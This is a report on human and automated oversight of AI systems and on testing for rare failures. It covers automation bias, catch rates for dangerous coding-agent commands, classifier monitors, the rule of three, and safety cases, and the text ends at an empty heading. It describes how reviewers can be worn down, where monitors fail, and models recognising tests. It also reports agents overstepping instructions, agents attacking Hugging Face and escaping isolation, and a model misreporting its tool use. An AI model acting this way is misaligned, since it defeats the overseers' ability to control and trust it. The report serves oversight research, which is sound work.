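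Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system faced a similar task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot can identify incoming missiles and aircraft and fire at them, with or without a person's confirmation. It misidentified two allied aircraft that spring, and three people died. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, attributed these incidents to a series of human and technical failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission (described in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

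In some of the Patriot incidents, an operator had to confirm the target and confirmed one that the system had misidentified. Army guidance made automatic operation the default, and training relied on rote drills. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The operators who confirmed false targets made an error, but they were largely doing what the Army had taught them.

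The Defense Science Board also noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over a region with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very unlikely failure could be expected at some point, and a person who had repeatedly seen the system identify aircraft correctly would then have had only moments to notice the error.

Executives can become complacent about their own products. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried the company's Autopilot driver assistance in 2016, weeks before its first fatal US crash. In an email praising the system, he admitted that he had got so comfortable he missed exits "because I was immersed in emails or calls". His trial showed that Autopilot steered well, but also that even a driver who knew the rules would stop watching, which was at least as important for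 a decision about releasing it.

### Doctors and AI advice

Recent experiments with doctors have found strong automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

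| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A real product would probably make mistakes less often, which would harm fewer patients but might also leave radiologists less prepared for each mistake.

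*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice left their decisions worse than if they had received none. The paper also notes that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

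The results from a real clinic are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. The researchers could distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the chatbot. But the test was for a general change in the notes, and could easily have missed a few cases in which a doctor followed rare bad advice.

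### Programmers and coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of people overseeing AI agents. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the coding agent tested. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in a test environment, where it asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

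If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, 864 of the 1,000 in the earlier example would get through. Careful programmers probably catch more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, the commands were obvious and the testers knew they were being evaluated, so ordinary users are unlikely to catch anything close to 99%.

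The planted commands are much better evidence than approval or rejection rates. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if only one in 10,000 were dangerous. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

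Interviews support the idea that people approve requests by habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files, and found that problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a short script may look routine even though the script could do almost anything.

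Even people who check an AI's work can miss errors that have no visible effects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed its tests, and some contained a defect that the tests did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, either because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem or because they misread the evidence when they found it. A committee is therefore unlikely to learn much by asking overseers whether they are paying attention.

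Attackers could exploit these weaknesses in human oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. If reviewers catch a third as many dangerous commands after 50 requests as they do at the start, an attacker is more likely to get one approved by waiting.

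### When AI does the checking

AI companies have begun using AI instead of people to check what AI agents do. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier examines the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. Anthropic says the classifier stopped an agent from shutting down processes on about 2,000 groups of programs and deleting training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

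The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. If people reviewing behind the classifier did no better, they would catch about 5% of its misses. A committee that added a 13.6% human catch rate to the classifier's 89% would therefore mostly be counting the same commands twice.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped a user's instructions. The sample is too small for a precise estimate. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and it recommends that people check important changes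 to live systems themselves. Those people will have had less practice than before, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with a team of AI agents. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' known errors, and the agents caught most of the rest. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human was useful for judging whether a result made physical sense. The percentages exclude any errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones a release committee would most want to know about.

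Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working, and the same question applies to an AI that checks an agent's work. The staff overseeing the checker may become complacent about it, as they did about the agent. Because the checker is wrong less often than they are, they will have even fewer chances to learn what its failures look like. No AI company has published a measurement of how well its staff catch these failures.

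### When people trust the machine too little

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a person, such as how well business school applicants would do on the course. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

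This finding and the research on automation bias may apply to different kinds of error, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, whereas overseers of AI agents usually see a long run of successes, and the dangerous errors may be the ones they never notice. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed accepted an AI's output without much thought until it cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". It is unclear how long such caution lasts.

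Distrusting a system can also be dangerous. The US Navy trained crews of its AEGIS air defense system to rely on their own judgment. In 1988, during a battle with Iranian boats, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. People can also disregard a correct warning without the stress of battle, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of June 27, 2026. A committee should therefore ask how often overseers will approve a bad action and how often they will dismiss a correct alarm.

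### Keeping people attentive

Planting known errors is one of the few methods that have reduced the low-prevalence effect in experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the Ts in those displays when the researchers added 50 others, many or all of them with a T, and told the students afterwards whether they had been right. Many countries use a similar system at airports, where software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener about each one.

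The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Students who mostly saw planted Ts did not get much better at finding Os. Planting deleted files in an agent's work might therefore help programmers notice deleted files but not leaked passwords, let alone a failure nobody has thought of. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planting cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

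A more dependable use of planted errors is to measure the catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting them in agents' output to detect when an overseer's judgment is getting worse. If a company had guessed that its staff catch 99% of errors, but they caught only 140 of 200 realistic planted ones, it could revise its estimate to 70%, give or take about 6 points. That estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. Bainbridge warned that making a machine fail more often on purpose would destroy operators' trust in it, so the company should probably tell staff soon afterwards which errors it planted.

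Asking people to review fewer actions may help more than urging them to concentrate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that Microsoft wants agents to refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in one test and 89% of dangerous ones in another. At roughly those rates, a filter applied to 10 million actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, would flag about 40,000 harmless actions and 890 dangerous ones. If people reviewed only the flagged actions, about 2% of what they saw would be dangerous, instead of 0.01%. Spending a minute on each would take about a twentieth of the time needed to spend five seconds on all 10 million. But reviewers would never see the 110 dangerous actions that the filter missed.

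Better information would help people review the actions that still need their approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a permission request should show whether the user could reverse the action. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and people in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment caught the failures they could see. A coding agent could show which files a command will delete, along with the command itself.

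### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual in mentioning automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

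As first passed, the Act applied these rules from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk systems, and a year later to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A general-purpose coding agent is not usually high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not cover most of the permission requests programmers now approve.

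Warning overseers about automation bias may do little if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent it. A developer could give the warning, provide a stop button and still have overseers who miss most serious errors. The requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding, and a regulator could reasonably ask for the results of a test with planted errors. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a company that found its overseers caught 70% of errors would still have to decide whether that was enough.

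## What can testing show about failures never yet seen?

If human overseers miss most rare errors, a company needs evidence that its AI system hardly ever makes them. The best result a release committee can get from testing is that nobody found a serious failure. Even 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses, but it is easy to read "no failure found" as "no failure exists". Surgeons, aircraft engineers and makers of self-driving cars have faced this problem for decades. More recently, AI developers have looked for ways around it in experiments on their own models.

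### The rule of three

As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died or even had complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication that didn't occur in one series of operations can still happen to a later patient. They recommended a simple formula for estimating how large the risk could be.

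Suppose that each test has the same chance p of revealing a failure, and that the tests are independent. The chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n clean tests would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

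| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used evaluations of a million items to compare language models on school mathematics problems that they almost always solve. On one type of problem, one model failed 0.025% of the time and another 0.061%. On a test of 1,000 such problems, the first would have had a 78% chance of a perfect score and the second a 54% chance, so the test would often have shown no difference between them.

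The upper bound is pessimistic, and the true failure rate could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes people who use the bound as an estimate of the risk, because the pessimism builds up when they combine several bounds. For example, suppose 1,000 tests look for ten kinds of failure and find none. Adding ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3%. But the tests found no failure of any kind, so the bound for all ten together is still 0.3%.

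### What makes a test count

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the tests are independent, and that whoever grades the answers notices every failure. AI tests often break all three assumptions. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, and the model nearly always treats each question the same way, the tests provide little more evidence than 100 would, so the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

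*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. Engineers looking for faults choose hard or suspicious cases, but to measure how often a system will fail, they need cases that occur as often in the test as in real use, or a way to correct for the difference. A red team (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) may find a fault that a random sample would miss, but its success rate is not the failure rate that users will experience. That failure rate also varies between users, since one person may often ask the kind of question that triggers a fault and another may never ask it.

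The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. But rare faults matter more when a product is widely used. If a million copies of a program ran all the time, one of these 5,000-year faults would cause about 200 failures a year.

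### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

For some aircraft systems, regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a requirement. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

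t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for that long, or about 114,000 years. Someone with good reasons to trust the program could start from a more favorable belief, but then very little of their confidence would come from the test.

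A developer's good record helps less than one might expect. If we know only that its last n products met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will meet it, or 90% after eight successes.

Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most common faults appear first, so each later repair removes a smaller risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failures to rule that out. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model to remove one bad behavior, because the training may change other behaviors too.

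*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar statistics to self-driving cars and found that test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. US driving results in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, showing that a car is at least as safe takes about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 14 years to cover that distance. The fleet would need about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years, to have even odds of showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, because chance variation could easily obscure a difference that small.

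Chatbots are much easier to test than cars because a company can run thousands of conversations at once. But real conversations still far outnumber the tested ones, so the company has to draw conclusions about many uses it hasn't tested.

### Forecasting from near failures

A test gives more information if it shows how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet occurred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it the next time. A single test would almost certainly record a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behavior, which is 0.01% in this example.

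Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They gave each query a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability, and plotted each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under certain conditions these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries more dangerous than any in the test.

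In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements from a test of 1,000 queries. −log p fell by a quarter from the first row to the second. If the trend continues in a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Most dangerous query out of | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
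| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

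In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one harmful sentence because they could calculate it quickly, though a model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, such as an ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but a model that picks a safe answer on a questionnaire may act differently when it has real tools.

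The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the straight line continues. Jones and colleagues never extended the line beyond 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Because the line depends on only ten queries, one unusual query can also change the forecast considerably.

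### Later work on rare behavior

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used fewer samples to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a query, not just one particular sentence. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to cause harm, then weighted each answer from this unsafe version by how likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

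Angell and colleagues also showed that a single harmless answer can be misleading. One version of Meta's Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. Wording also made a difference, as Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when another AI model reworded the question. These were fairly small models answering one message at a time, and the method needs access to a model's weights, so most outsiders could not apply it to the leading commercial models.

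In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers that waste computing power. Their method needs only a model's answers, and it splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, they might find the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts, and keep the 10% of those with the longest answers. After three rounds, they would have reached an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. They made the prompts by converting random numbers into text, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method is better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

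The work closest to a real release decision is OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model, reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). For the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed most between models, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before. Overall, however, it was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

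The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. The limit set by sample size is harder to overcome, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

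### Use that does not resemble the tests

If 1% of a billion uses are of a kind the tests never included, the rule of three provides no bound for those 10 million uses. This can easily happen with a new model, because people try things the old one could not do, and attackers change their methods when the first ones fail. Williams and colleagues note that old conversations may not reveal risks from a model's new tools. Importance sampling and extreme value theory do not help either, since both describe the tail of the queries the researchers chose.

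A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam. Recognizing a test when asked does not prove that a model behaves differently in one. But in tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

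If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a million clean results would tightly bound its failure rate only for situations where it thinks someone is watching. Replayed conversations are much harder to recognize as tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as such. For agents that use tools, engineers had another AI model imitate the tools' replies, since letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict. With enough background material, a third model could not tell these imitations from real sessions.

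### When copies of a model fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. On average, one copy fails each day. If the copies fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in 10 million. If anything that makes one copy fail makes them all fail, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that all 1,000 fail at once. Tests of single copies cannot distinguish these cases, because each copy fails equally often in both.

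Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that triggers a fault in one will often trigger it in the others. Agents can also influence each other, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Simultaneous failures matter most where losses are heavy-tailed, because one could do more damage than all the isolated failures before it.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose a way to deal with failures that tests miss. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues use "black swan" for a rare input that makes an AI system misbehave catastrophically, and accept that no developer can show that every copy will always behave safely. They suggest making the overall setup fault-tolerant, as car makers do by giving each wheel its own brake. For example, "watchdog" models could check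 an agent's actions, so that three models would have to misbehave at once to cause a disaster.

If three watchdogs each fail 1 time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that defeats all three, such as a single trick that works on each of them, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 times as high.

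Clymer and colleagues recognize this danger and list possible common causes, including similar training data, a single attack that works on every model, and models that wait for a chance to misbehave together. They recommend training the watchdogs on different data and checking whether their mistakes still coincide. They also think a gradual release would reveal a rise in independent failures before these became frequent enough to coincide, but say that correlated failures might come without warning. They rate this kind of argument as moderately strong at best, partly because nobody can be sure the list of common causes is complete.

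Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments with ordinary software in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version. If 10% of inputs are difficult, and each of two programs fails on 1% of those and on no others, each program fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures are independent among the difficult inputs, both fail on 1 input in 100,000, ten times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. Similarly, the people who reviewed Claude Code's commands tended to miss the same dangerous ones as the AI classifier did.

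Although extra checks are still worth having, it is a mistake to multiply their failure rates together without evidence that the failures are independent. A company can get that evidence by testing the agent and its checks together, but it would then need 3 billion tests without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Even a sound test can lead to a wrong conclusion if there is a mistake in the argument built on it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

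P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence mattered for the same reason, even though METR agreed with the conclusion.

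A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the calculation. The researchers and hospital staff weren't assessing catastrophic risks, but people who write safety cases are unlikely to be thousands of times more careful than they are.

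Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. In an AI safety case, the theory might wrongly assume that an AI with hidden goals would reveal them in its written reasoning. The model of how people will use the AI might leave out long sessions. A bug in the grading program might count failures as successes. These mistakes would be hard to discover from the test results, which would look clean.

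If an argument puts a risk at 30%, a flaw in it could have overstated the risk as easily as understated it. But if the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and hardly any lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning was obviously far larger than that.

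The formula also has a weakness, because its result depends on two guesses. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be about two in a billion. A sensible value for that chance is the risk people would have assumed before they heard the argument. That risk may be tiny for a model that can do little harm, but it may not be for an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

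A second argument can reduce the total risk a lot if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Two safety arguments that rely on the same tests are not independent, even if different teams wrote them.

### Using clean tests, proofs and limits

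After 10,000 tests without a failure, a committee may reasonably conclude that failures its graders would notice happen less than 3 times in 10,000 uses, as long as people use this version of the model in ways that resemble the tests. That may be enough for rude answers or faulty code, but it is not nearly enough for a failure that would be disastrous even once. Suppose a release is worthwhile only if the total chance of disaster is below 0.1%, and people will use the system a billion times. The failure rate must then be below one in a trillion per use, and showing that by testing alone would take 3 trillion tests without a failure.

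A formal proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, because it shows that a program has a certain property, such as never opening a network connection without permission, for every possible input. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 1993 they knew of no problem simple enough for proofs to give practically complete assurance. Engineers have since proved important properties of whole operating system kernels, but these proofs also rely on descriptions that may not match reality. Proofs are more useful for the software that confines a model than for the model itself, because a developer can state precisely what it means to block a connection, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful answer.

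*Design for Validation*, a paper about aircraft computers, recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not depend on anything engineers cannot measure accurately. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes one way to do this, which is to pair a complex program with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. If the complex program fails 1 time in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because a backup with no faults works on difficult inputs too. A short program that blocks every command to delete a file might serve as such a backup, but an AI watchdog could not, because nobody could seriously claim that a large neural network has no faults.

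A company that limits use needs less evidence from testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it can expect at most about three failures in 10,000 uses, compared with 300,000 in a billion uses. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can also help decide how fast to expand. If a system has not failed so far and the committee knows nothing else about it, the chance of no failure is 91% while total use grows by a tenth, but only 10% while it grows tenfold.

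Limiting what a system can do is even better when a failure must never happen. If an agent has no password for a hospital's live records, nobody needs to estimate how often it would try to delete them. The committee must still make sure the agent cannot get the password some other way. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they took over a shared service that the isolation depended on.

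## Do methods for correcting judgment improve release decisions?

A company that limits what its AI system can do still has to judge which limits are enough. Psychologists and managers have devised many ways to improve such judgments, such as changing how people think about a plan, binding the organization to a rule, or bringing in outsiders. Trials of these methods have mostly involved students, engineers and analysts working on other problems, and no AI company has published a trial on its own release committee. The best evidence about binding rules in AI comes from how companies acted in 2026, when some of those rules became inconvenient.

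### Imagining that the release has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly. Each member privately writes down possible reasons, the members read them out in turn, and the leader revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method in 2007, wanted to reduce overconfidence and draw out doubts that people normally keep to themselves. A premortem might have helped the OpenAI testers who thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off, because they would have been expected to find fault with it.

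The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in a 1989 experiment gave about 30% more reasons for future outcomes, but nobody checked whether the reasons were any good. Klein had wrongly cited the experiment as showing that people became 30% better at correctly identifying such reasons.

A 2016 experiment that Collins describes is more convincing. Working in teams, 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The researchers had based the plan on a real project that ran into unforeseen trouble. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that an expert panel considered both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the risks the real planners had missed. Gallop (2018), in *How to Catch a Black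 Swan*, calls such risks black swans, though they were evidently foreseeable if teams could find them in 45 minutes.

Premortems reliably make people less confident, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In a small experiment reported in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), students who imagined that a cybersecurity plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who did an unrelated task. Lower confidence would help an overconfident committee, but it could make a well-calibrated one too cautious.

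*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) describes four studies in which 2,345 people made predictions about sports or set goals for their health or for solving word puzzles. Those who did a premortem, imagining that they had failed, tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A release committee might similarly list hackers and careless users but overlook its own tests. However, these participants were individuals thinking about personal results. In a separate experiment with 52 Army cadets, teams that held premortems made fewer errors in field exercises.

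Listing a risk can also make people too comfortable with it. Dillon, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process*, cite research suggesting that managers are more willing to continue after a problem they had predicted, because the project still seems to be on track. They recommend working out what each risk would mean and how to reduce it.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems in government and worried that the results would leak, or that participants would use them to delay or weaken a plan, so they met quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. An AI company that expects lawsuits might be tempted to do the same, but then nobody could check later whether it had acted on the warnings. EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, recommends premortems after using them for almost eight years. It reports that teams found up to 60 risks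 in about half a day, though this count doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented.

### Considering the opposite

Another method, aimed at confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, is to ask people how they would have judged the evidence if it had pointed the other way. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to people with strong views on it. Telling them to be fair made little difference, but their bias fell greatly when they were asked whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had been reversed. The students who listed weaknesses in their own side of a lawsuit did something similar.

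A preregistered experiment in 2023 tested whether considering the opposite, a lesson about bias or an appeal to social norms would reduce people's tendency to rate evidence more highly when they agreed with it. None did so significantly. How well considering the opposite works may depend on the subject or on how specific the task is. A committee could make the task specific by writing down, before it sees any user ratings, which results would lead it to hold the update back.

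### Training people to avoid bias

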